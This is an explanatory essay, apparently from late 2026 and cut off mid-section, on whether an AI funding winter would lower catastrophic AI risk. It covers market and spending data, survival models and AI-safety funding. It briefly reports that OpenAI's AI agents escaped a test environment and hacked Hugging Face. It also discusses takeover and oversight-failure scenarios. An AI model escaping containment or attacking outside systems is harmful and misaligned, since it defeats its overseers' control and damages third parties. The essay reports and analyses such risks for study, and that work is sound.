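# Would an AI winter reduce catastrophic risk, and could robot-driven automation threaten human survival within twenty years?

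## What an AI winter is and where AI funding stands in late 2026

An AI winter is a period of years in which interest in artificial intelligence and funding for it fall sharply and stay low. The term dates from a 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where the researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned that enthusiasm for the field had become excessive. They described a chain reaction, retold in Realtid's Swedish article *”Blaskig vinter” nästa anhalt för AI*, in which AI falls short of inflated expectations, the press turns pessimistic, and funders make deep cuts. The field had already gone through one AI winter in the 1970s, and it entered another when the market for specialised AI computers called Lisp machines collapsed in 1987.

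Investors dread another AI winter, but some people who fear AI hope for one because they think less funding would reduce the danger, or at least delay it. By danger they usually mean catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of civilisation. Extinction, the death of every human being, is the extreme case. A society could collapse, or people could permanently lose control of AI systems, while billions of people remained alive, so neither outcome in itself counts as extinction.

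Much of the worry concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The more capable a system is, the more harm it does if it pursues something else. How much it could do without people depends on whether it is self-sufficient, meaning that the AI, together with the machines, mines, factories and power plants it is joined to, can maintain and expand itself without human labour. No such AI exists in 2026. People still make the chips, build the data centres and run the power stations, so an AI that wiped them out would soon lose its electricity.

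### Four kinds of slowdown

Talk of an AI winter often runs together four events that can happen separately.

A market correction is a fall in the prices of AI-related shares, which may or may not reduce spending on AI development. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 20.6% in July 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). Yet from July to September, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent 22% more on buildings and equipment than in the previous quarter (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

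An AI winter, or funding winter, is a loss of funding for AI. It can happen without safety restrictions, a fall in share prices or a halt in technical progress. The British government cut its support for AI research at most universities after a scathing 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. There were hardly any AI shares at the time, nobody had restricted the research because it was dangerous, and the technology was still improving in some places. At Stanford, for example, researchers were building MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections.

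A capability plateau is a period when AI systems stop improving, regardless of spending. Software for transcribing telephone conversations nearly plateaued in the 2000s. Its error rates hardly improved for much of the decade, although DARPA, the US military's research agency, kept funding the work. Progress resumed only when researchers turned to deep neural networks around 2011.

The last of the four is a deliberate slowdown, in which companies or governments choose to pause or limit AI development. A partial example is the American export ban on selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, described in LaC News24's Italian report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Those companies have kept raising money and releasing models, and in July 2026 one of the models, Moonshot AI's cheap Kimi K3, set off a fall in American technology shares, according to Investing News Network's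 *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026).

People who want an AI winter for safety reasons gain little from a correction that leaves research budgets intact, so it matters which of the two is now under way.

### Share prices in the autumn of 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an American index heavy in technology companies, fell 2.37% on 4 December to close at 24,186.78, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The news site The Next Web had put a slightly higher close, on 5 November, at about 12% below October's record, so the December close was a little further below it. The drop had been larger in late November, at about 18%, according to NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026).

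Chip shares fell harder. The PHLX index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had fallen more than 10% in two consecutive months. At the end of November it was 35.5% below its June record but, as Ehsan points out, still up 33% for the year because it had climbed so steeply before June.

Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) links the selling to doubt about whether AI can earn enough to justify what companies are spending on chips and data centres. The latest reason for doubt was revenue at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its annualised revenue (a yearly projection from current sales) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% short of the company's own target. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase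 Revenue*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, attributes much of this to a lacklustre debut for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. The selling also had causes that had little to do with AI's earning power, including rising interest rates and a leadership crisis at Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The final offering totalled 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion, as finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic a Millionaire-Maker Stock at These Valuations?* (2026) reports; the figure of $81 billion in other accounts covers only the base offering. The shares touched $115.10 on the first day, fell to $73.85 six days later, and reached a record $122.18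 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

Anthropic raised a further $26 billion or so privately, from a group that included Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom. The article on finanzen.at takes these purchases as a sign of conviction among companies that can closely observe demand for Claude. That is partly fair, but these companies also sell Anthropic its computing, so some of their money will come back to them as orders. The European Central Bank has warned that such circular links make the industry's debts less transparent, as The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* notes. Still, Anthropic raised close to $120 billion in the week when the Nasdaq lost all its gains for the year. OpenAI is finding it harder to raise money. It wants $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $30 billion or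 more at $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

### What companies are spending

Share prices record what investors expect. An AI winter would have to appear in what companies spend, and there the latest figures are still going up. Fitzgerald adds up the capital spending (outlays on long-lived things such as servers and buildings) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It came to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% above a year earlier and a record. Their plans for the full year have grown since January, though they slipped slightly in October:

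| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of July | As of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

Microsoft made its $5 billion cut because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The same article gives the clearest example of a company maintaining its spending despite a falling share price. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported that cloud revenue had more than doubled and that it had spent $51.4 billion in the quarter. Its shares fell almost 13%, their worst one-day fall ever, but it kept its spending plan.

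Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027, and Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies is as high as $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24. The companies themselves have offered only phrases such as "increase significantly", and they did so at the end of October, before the worst of the November selling.

Nvidia's slightly more recent results, published on 17 November, show quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The quarter ended on 25 October, so most of those sales reflect decisions customers made before the slump. Nvidia's forecast of about $130 billion for the current quarter is a better guide to the present. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the company also raised its commitments to suppliers from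 $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly through multiyear contracts for memory chips. Nvidia would be unlikely to sign those contracts if it expected demand to collapse. The figures warrant some caution, since Nvidia has said it will file its formal quarterly report late because of the scandal around its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

AI developers have made spending commitments that run for years. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Anthropic's total is less certain because the company redacted it in its IPO filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites two estimates. Reuters, using an earlier confidential prospectus, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion by including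 potential spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice the company's annualized revenue last spring.

According to the same filing, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion on the computing that serves its customers and at least $5.9 billion on training new models, research and internal use. Selling access to Claude therefore more than covers the cost of running it, but Anthropic needs investors to pay for its next models and the computing capacity ordered for them.

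### A correction, so far

On this evidence, the AI sector is in a market correction in late 2026, and the correction is severe for chip shares. It is not an AI winter, because spending has not fallen, let alone stayed low for years. It is not a deliberate slowdown either. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI development to slow, chip shares dropped but recovered within about a week, and spending continued.

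Spending would have to fall very far to cause a winter. In the third quarter, the four big companies spent 84% as much as in all of 2024, which puts their 2024 total at about $250 billion. If their 2026 budgets halved, they would still be spending about $365 billion a year, well above the 2024 level, which nobody at the time called a winter.

Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains*, a Bulgarian summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, describes how lower share prices can still reduce investment. They make it harder to raise money, so companies put off new data centres. Chipmakers and equipment suppliers then lose orders, and their lower revenues reduce investment further. The big four have less protection against this than they had a year ago. Their combined free cash flow, the money left over after capital spending, was $62 billion over the past twelve months,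 70% less than in the twelve months before. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. The big four increasingly borrow to build, and borrowing has become more expensive. Together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

Economists disagree about how far along that route the industry is. Joseph Brusuelas of the consultancy RSM thinks the bubble is deflating without bursting, while Wolf von Rotberg of the bank J. Safra Sarasin sees signs that the build-out may slow; NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data* quotes both. The economist Paul Krugman won't say whether this is the turning point, but argues that a burst AI bubble would almost surely bring a recession and years of higher unemployment. The investor Ruchir Sharma expects severe but temporary damage that would not stop the technology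 from advancing as the speculation fades, according to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*.

### What AI can do now

AI capabilities have risen quickly over the past year, even though GPT-6.2 disappointed OpenAI's customers. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. In October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month, an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. AI systems are still worse at inventing new AI methods. The research group Epoch AI asked two models that autumn to match a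 recent human improvement in training, and the better one achieved 15% of the gain. All of this work is done on a computer, and running a mine or a factory requires other abilities.

### The two claims

The first claim is that an AI winter would reduce the danger from AI, or at least delay it. A delay would reduce the danger only if people used the time well or if later AI were safer to build.

The second is that robot-driven automation could end human survival within about twenty years. If AI and robots could run industry on their own, AI would no longer depend on people to keep it running. The twenty-year figure doesn't come from any single author. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC in May 2024 that there was an even chance of having to confront AI that tries to take over in five to twenty years. For *Thousands of AI Authors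 on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2047. The date was 2116 when the researchers were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. Neither source forecasts that robots will have killed people by these dates, since Hinton was speaking of a takeover and the survey was about work.

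## The case that a funding winter would lower the risk

People who want an AI winter for safety reasons make two independent arguments. The first is that researchers and governments would have more years to prepare if dangerous AI arrived later. The second is that companies short of money would find it harder to resist restrictions.

### More years to prepare

Building superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, is already a hard problem, and making it safe requires solving alignment as well. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that a developer who skips this extra work is likely to finish first. Similarly, physicists built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but when McAleese was writing, nobody had yet generated electricity from controlled fusion.

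A winter would help most if it slowed the development of more powerful AI without slowing alignment research much. That is conceivable, because training the largest models takes billions of dollars from investors, while governments and donors can pay for alignment researchers, if the donors don't lose interest too. A winter would also give governments more time to negotiate an international limit on AI or set up a system for tracking the chips that train it, either of which would take years.

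But delay would also prolong humanity's exposure to other dangers, many of which an aligned superintelligence could remove. To compare these dangers with the risk from AI, McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain exposed to it. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the arrival of a new technology. Superintelligent AI is a step risk because it would soon either cause a catastrophe or, if aligned, protect people from later ones.

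McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent), and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. The risk would then be about 46% for AI built in 2026 and would approach zero in the early 2070s. Delay also prolongs exposure to state risks such as nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and asteroids, but McAleese adds up estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord and gets a total of only 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

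Other new technologies matter more. Ord puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, at about 8% this century, not far below the 10% for AI. McAleese still thinks an extra year of delay might be worthwhile, but not a delay of centuries. At some point alignment researchers would run out of easy improvements, and another year without AI's protection would then add more risk than it removed.

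This argument rests mostly on the estimate of one point a year, which McAleese admits is very uncertain. The estimate depends on three influences roughly cancelling out. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, which slows progress, but their numbers grow, and their work becomes more relevant as the systems they study come to resemble the dangerous ones. An AI winter would upset that balance, because fewer people might enter the field and researchers would wait longer for the systems they most need to study. McAleese was writing about delay in general, and does not count slower AI as reliably beneficial, partly because cheap hardware might accumulate and let more groups build dangerous AI.

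### What ten years would be worth

A formula makes the trade-off easier to see. The figures below are illustrative.

Survival = (1 − r)^T × (1 − p·e^(−kT))

T is the number of years by which the winter delays dangerous AI, which may be fewer than the winter lasts. The yearly chance that something else destroys humanity is r, the chance that AI does so if there is no delay is p, and k is the yearly rate at which preparation reduces that chance. The first bracket, raised to the power T, is the probability of surviving the wait, and the second is the probability of surviving AI when it arrives. The exponential means each year of preparation removes the same share of the remaining AI risk, so the gains shrink over time.

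Suppose that r is 0.1%, slightly more than Ord's figures imply, that p is 20% and that k is 5%. Preparation then lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point in the first year, as in McAleese's estimate. Without delay, the chance of survival is 80%. A ten-year delay lowers the risk from AI to about 12% but adds a 1% risk from other dangers, so the chance of survival rises to about 87%.

| Yearly effect of preparation (k) | No delay | 10 years' delay | 30 years' delay |
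|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk falls 5% a year | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| AI risk falls 1% a year | 80% | 81% | 83% |
| No effect | 80% | 79% | 78% |
| AI risk grows 1% a year | 80% | 77% | 71% |

The third row assumes that researchers learn nothing and governments pass no laws during the delay. AI is then just as dangerous when it arrives, and people have lived through ten more years of other dangers without its help. The chance of survival falls to about 79%. In this formula, all of the benefit of a delay comes from k.

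Still, k does not have to be large. In the first year of delay, other dangers reduce an 80% chance of survival by 0.1% of its value, or 0.08 percentage points, while preparation raises it by k times 20%. A short delay therefore lowers the overall risk if k, the yearly reduction in AI risk from preparation, is more than 0.4%. That threshold depends heavily on how dangerous AI is to begin with. If p is 5%, preparation must reduce it by about 1.9% a year. At McAleese's 50%, 0.1% is enough. So two people who agree about how fast alignment research is going can still disagree about whether a winter would help.

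Ten years of delay would also gain about seven points if people used the time well, and lose less than one if they didn't use it at all. On these figures, a one-in-ten chance that they would use it well is about enough to justify the delay. This is probably the strongest point in favor of the argument from time, but it fails if preparation can go backwards, as in the last row of the table. That could happen if a winter scattered the people who understand AI or left their methods out of date.

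A longer delay is not always better. With k at 5%, the chance of survival peaks at about 94% after a delay of roughly 46 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to about 2%. After that, the other dangers grow faster than the risk from AI shrinks. The formula spreads those dangers evenly over time, which is unrealistic for step risks. If engineered pandemics became much easier to cause in the 2040s, a delay that ran past that date would add more risk than the table shows. McAleese proposes slowing the riskiest technologies together and speeding up the protective ones. An AI winter would slow only AI, and nobody would choose which parts of AI it slowed.

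On the other hand, r should include only the dangers that aligned AI would remove. McAleese assumes that it would remove practically every danger. If it could do little about nuclear war, for instance, people would lose less by waiting for it.

### A weaker industry

Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner who has worked with the protest group Stop AI, argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) that a crash would weaken AI companies politically. In the crash Ellen describes, share prices fall and investors stop funding companies that lose billions of dollars a year. Those companies owe their political influence to money and to a widespread belief that their technology will soon transform the economy, and a crash would damage both. Executives would be busy trying to save their businesses, journalists would turn on companies they had praised, and the public would be angry about the waste.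 For a short time, opponents could win restrictions that the industry would have blocked during a boom.

Most of the restrictions Ellen wants are ordinary: limits on computing power, curbs on web scraping, protection for workers, and liability for harm caused by products. Ellen also wants governments to enforce existing laws. Another suggestion is approval before sale, under which developers would design each model for specified uses and independent auditors would vet the safety tests.

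People can support all of this without believing that AI could cause extinction. Ellen thinks support will have to rest on other concerns, since talk of powerful AI will sound ridiculous after a crash. Artists want to stop companies from copying their work, environmentalists object to the data centres, and other groups are fighting deepfakes or poor working conditions. Ellen hopes that together they could make general-purpose models very hard to develop commercially, which would also reduce the danger from advanced AI.

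Ellen prefers a funding crash to waiting for a serious accident to alarm people. Nobody knows when such an accident would happen. One big enough to persuade governments would mean AI could already do enormous harm, and even then companies might find backers for supposedly safer versions. A crash could come earlier, before AI systems can do much on their own. That advantage has shrunk since Ellen wrote, because AI can now complete much more freelance work.

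In 2024 Ellen expected a crash within a few years. It seemed less likely after that year's American election, because the incoming administration had close ties to technology investors and looked ready to race ahead with AI whether or not there was a need for it, but Ellen still put the chance at 80% or more. In spring 2025 Ellen wrote that the bubble would most likely burst by 2027. The slump in the autumn of 2026 hasn't yet produced the conditions the argument depends on, since Anthropic could still raise huge sums.

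Readers who commented on Ellen's post doubted that a crash would do so much damage. They argued that Google has plenty of money, and that Microsoft or Amazon could rescue the developers they have backed. Companies could also quickly cut training spending and keep selling their existing models, helped by cheap computing. One commenter expected only investors to be outraged, and said they are used to losing money. Ellen replied that the failure of one leading company would hurt the others, because the whole industry depends on investors believing in future returns, and that many groups outside finance were already angry about AI. But Ellen conceded that OpenAI and Anthropic could probably survive a winter if they raised enough money beforehand, which Anthropic has since roughly done.

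Past crashes give the argument mixed support. Ellen has compared the AI boom to the dot-com bubble, whose collapse wiped out weak internet companies but did little to restrain the strong ones. Google and Microsoft now use the internet to dominate much of the American economy. The financial crisis of 2008 is a better precedent. After it, central banks came to rely on stress tests, which check whether a bank could withstand a sudden shock, and they still use them. However, those tests dealt with the failures that had caused the crisis. After an AI crash, the obvious failures would be bad investments and unpaid debts, and a government could respond by protecting investors better and leave AI development alone.

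In the same discussion, Ellen accepts that a crash is "by itself not enough" to stop companies from building automated systems into society. To get laws passed while the companies are weak, campaigners would need an organised movement, which would take years to build. The argument from power therefore depends on what campaigners do before the crash as well as after it.

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, also look for a moment when public anger could lead to restrictions, but they expect it to come from AI's success. If AI destroys jobs quickly, they argue, labour movements in many countries could force governments to ban research into more powerful systems. They think the losses must be sudden, because when jobs disappear slowly, workers tend to blame themselves for failing to retrain, and governments can calm them with small concessions. An AI winter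 would probably slow automation and so weaken this pressure, which means campaigners can't count on both a winter and a backlash against sudden job losses.

Both plans would also have to produce lasting, worldwide restrictions. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne doubt that job losses would lead to them. In a reply to Sterri and Skjelbred, they argue that labour unrest has usually delayed automation without stopping it, as the Luddites found in the English textile industry. New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, is a rare exception. A European ban might have no effect on the United States or China, and any country that refused to join would gain an economic lead. Restrictions that follow a crash would face the same difficulty. The philosophers also argue that the more widely an economy uses AI, the harder it becomes to give up, which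 supports Ellen's preference for acting early.

### Putting off the danger and removing it

A winter could make the next twenty years safer without making humanity more likely to survive in the end. Suppose that AI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone in 2040, and that a winter moves the date to 2050 but changes nothing else. The chance that AI causes extinction by 2046 would drop from 20% to zero, but the chance that it ever does so would still be 20%.

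The ten years would be worth having even if they didn't improve humanity's chance of survival. Billions of people would live longer, and children would grow up who otherwise might not. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne remark in a footnote to *AI Survival Stories* that if humanity is going to fail every test, it should want to fail later.

Their paper sorts the ways humanity could survive AI into four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. In the other two stories, AI becomes extremely powerful, but either its goals give it no reason to destroy people (alignment), or people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them (oversight). The paper counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's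 ability to direct their own lives as destruction.

A technical plateau is thus a capability plateau that never ends, or at least lasts for the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider. They doubt there will be one, since AI could help to improve AI. Even systems no cleverer than people might be dangerous if millions of them ran the economy and controlled weapons. Sceptics answer that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues say such obstacles may be better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few thousand years.

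A shortage of money is an even weaker barrier, because funding can return, as it did after both earlier AI winters. In another footnote, the paper treats a field held back by lack of funding as a borderline case between a technical and a cultural plateau, subject to the same objections. A ban also has to be stable, meaning that no country or company gains by breaking it. The philosophers cite two accidents as warnings that changed the course of a technology. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island helped hold back American nuclear power, but both are too recent to show that such an effect can last a thousand years.

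A temporary delay can still help. Sterri and Skjelbred count temporary moratoria among the bans worth having, because they give people more time to work on alignment and oversight. A funding winter could lower the risk even after it ended if it led to something lasting, such as a reliable way to align powerful AI or a treaty that stayed in force.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of the four protections fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each protection has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. It is about 66% if each has a 10% chance of working, and one in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that humanity might survive in some way missing from the list, for example because many rival AI systems hold one another in check. The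 results are therefore upper bounds, as Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle.

As an illustration, if the extra years of research raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 60%, the risk of destruction falls from 6.25% to 5%. It falls by the same amount if a crash instead raises the chance of a lasting ban from 50% to 60%. If the winter does neither, the risk stays at 6.25%, however long the winter lasts.

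The risk could also rise. Marco Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the four protections affect one another, so a failed attempt at one can damage the next. In Grossi's scenario, an accident frightens people, governments move towards a ban, and AI research loses its funding. Powerful AI still arrives, but more slowly and mostly by improving itself. People have not kept up with the research, so their oversight methods are out of date. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents led to research cuts that may have left the world with older, less safe reactors.

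The comparison is only suggestive, since Grossi does not show how much safer the missing reactors would have been. But the mechanism would work the same way whether fear or disappointed investors cut off the money. Suppose that a winter raised the chance of alignment to 60% but lowered the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 30%. The risk of destruction would be 7%, higher than without the winter. Grossi also imagines that a powerful AI might learn that people had tried to prevent its existence and treat those people as a threat. That worry is more speculative, and it hardly applies to a funding winter, because investors would be pulling out only to seek better returns.

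A winter may also do little about dangers from AI already in use. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that some risks build up as institutions come to depend on many connected AI systems. This could happen without AI becoming any more capable. Financial crises develop in a similar way, as banks gradually lose their resilience, nobody corrects it, and a shock then brings many of them down together. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if fairly weak AI could destroy humanity over hundreds of years, then by their definition there was no technical plateau. That preserves their definition but doesn't solve the practical problem, because companies that had stopped paying for new models could still install old ones in banks, hospitals and armies, and a fall in the price of AI would encourage them to do so.

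## The case that a winter would weaken protection against AI

An AI winter could interrupt preparation for dangerous AI as well as slow its development, so it would not necessarily give people more time to prepare. Many of the people who pay for AI safety research have much of their wealth in AI shares, and they might give less if those shares fell. Companies short of cash might cut safety testing before they cut products. Politicians might also stop listening to people who had warned them about powerful AI.

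### Where the money for AI safety comes from

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. To analyse the breach, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood relies on donations, including a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger thinks government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

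Coefficient gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). Most of its money has come from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Today's safety budgets therefore come more from wealth made at Meta, Facebook's parent, than from wealth made at Anthropic, though Meta's shares now also depend heavily on AI. The couple also invested early in Anthropic and moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

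Anthropic's shares will matter much more if its founders and staff keep their promises. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That pledge was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, about $100 billion at the low point in the first week of trading, and about $165 billion at the record price on 3 December.

Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches each share an employee donates with up to three more. TechCrunch estimates that the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares would be worth about $156 billion at a price of roughly $95 a share, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. These promises are mostly in shares, so they lose value as the price falls. The fund would also receive more shares if Anthropic's valuation rose far enough, but a crash would prevent that.

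Much of this money will go to other causes. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and about half of what Coefficient gives away this year will go to global health charities. The sums pledged therefore don't show what proportion of safety funding depends on Anthropic. That proportion is probably small today, since many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Within a few years, money tied to Anthropic could be the largest part of safety funding.

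TNW concludes that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing it grew stronger. The budget would fall roughly in proportion to the companies' valuations. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for charity. If they gave away 10% of it a year, they would give $37 billion, or $18.5 billion if the valuations halved. Donors could offset some of the drop by giving away a larger share of what they had left.

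Even a severe crash might leave more money for donations than there was recently. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. Anthropic's shares would have to fall by about two-thirds from the IPO price to bring the pledge back to that figure. The greater danger is to organisations that hire now, expecting gifts that never come. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the pledges are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them.

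Something similar happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good and has long supported AI safety. Nonprofits that had counted on FTX's promised grants lost them, and some money already paid out was clawed back. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, told Transformer that gifts from Anthropic's staff would not be clawed back, because the staff earned their shares legitimately. FTX's collapse is good evidence that a crash can suddenly cut off safety funding, but weaker evidence of how much an ordinary fall in share prices would reduce it.

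It is less clear that a crash would strengthen the case for auditing AI, because it might also slow AI down and leave fewer new systems to audit. Some donors hold AI shares so that they have more to spend on safety when AI advances quickly. If AI stalls, they have less money but also need less. This strategy, known as mission hedging, fails if shares fall while AI keeps improving, as happened in the autumn of 2026. It also does little for people who want to use a winter to prepare, because they would be short of money during those years.

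In the earlier example using the survival formula, a ten-year delay that people used well raised the chance of survival from 80% to 87%. If lost donations halved the effect of preparation, it would rise only to about 84%. Preparation would have to lose more than nine-tenths of its effect before the delay did harm. This estimate somewhat overstates the benefit of a winter, because it ignores the preparation lost in the years before AI would have arrived anyway. On the other hand, a given budget might buy more in a winter, when computing is cheap and AI companies are hiring fewer researchers. A shortage of money would probably reduce the benefit of a long delay without cancelling it. But a crash that cut donations without delaying AI would leave people less prepared.

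### Companies short of cash

AI companies do much of the safety testing themselves, and in a winter they would run short of money sooner than the charities would. Whether they would cut safety work before product work is mostly conjecture, because today's leading developers have never been through a funding winter.

The closest cases give mixed evidence. Microsoft disbanded an AI ethics team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. But it kept a separate office for responsible AI, and it was wealthy enough to be investing billions in OpenAI at the time. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, in May 2024. Investors were eager to fund OpenAI then, so a safety team can be disbanded even when money is not short.

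In Anthropic's accounts, products cover their own costs, while investors pay for training and research. If investors stopped paying, Anthropic would have good reason to protect its products and cut research, some of which is about safety. Yet training new models almost certainly costs far more than testing them, so a company desperate to save money could save most by training fewer models, which would also leave it fewer to test. It would be worse if a company could still afford to train a new model but needed to sell it quickly, because skipping tests might save months, even though it would save little money.

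Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that AI companies will find competitive pressure hard to resist unless the whole industry is held accountable. Shareholders may add to that pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a social purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value its shares less as a result. Its offering still set a record. Investors who had lost half their money might be less patient with a safety test that delayed a product, though this too is a guess.

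Outside evaluators give some protection against such cuts. METR does not take money from AI companies or their executives, so a company could not weaken it by cutting funding. But METR still needs donors, and it needs companies to give its researchers access.

### Warnings that seem to have failed

AI safety campaigners have mostly told politicians that AI will become more powerful than they expect, and sooner. After a crash, many politicians would conclude that the campaigners had been wrong. Warnings about extinction could sound like part of the sales pitch for a failed investment, and it might take years before anyone could pass a law based on them.

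*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that funders would move on, journalists and academic journals would lose interest, and talented young people would avoid the field. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The essay recommends that researchers draw attention to harm AI is already doing, such as chatbots manipulating vulnerable users, because these are small examples of the alignment problem. It also suggests working more closely with AI ethics researchers, whom people worried about superintelligence have often kept at a distance.

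The essay assumes that if there is a bubble, LLMs will not lead to AI as capable as people, which would at least mean more time to prepare. Readers disputed this. One argued that a surviving company such as Google could buy unfinished data centres, hire researchers from failed rivals, and then train much larger models. Another pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown ninefold in a year. AI's rapid progress in 2026 supports their objections.

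If AI really had stopped improving, forecasters who had predicted powerful AI by 2030 would have been wrong, and governments would be right to trust their next forecast less. It would be much more dangerous if share prices collapsed for financial reasons and politicians took the collapse as proof that AI was harmless.

### Why AI could survive a crash better than AI policy

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, considers that scenario in *Bubble Politics*, an essay he published in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people. He expects AI to change the world soon but still thinks a bubble could burst.

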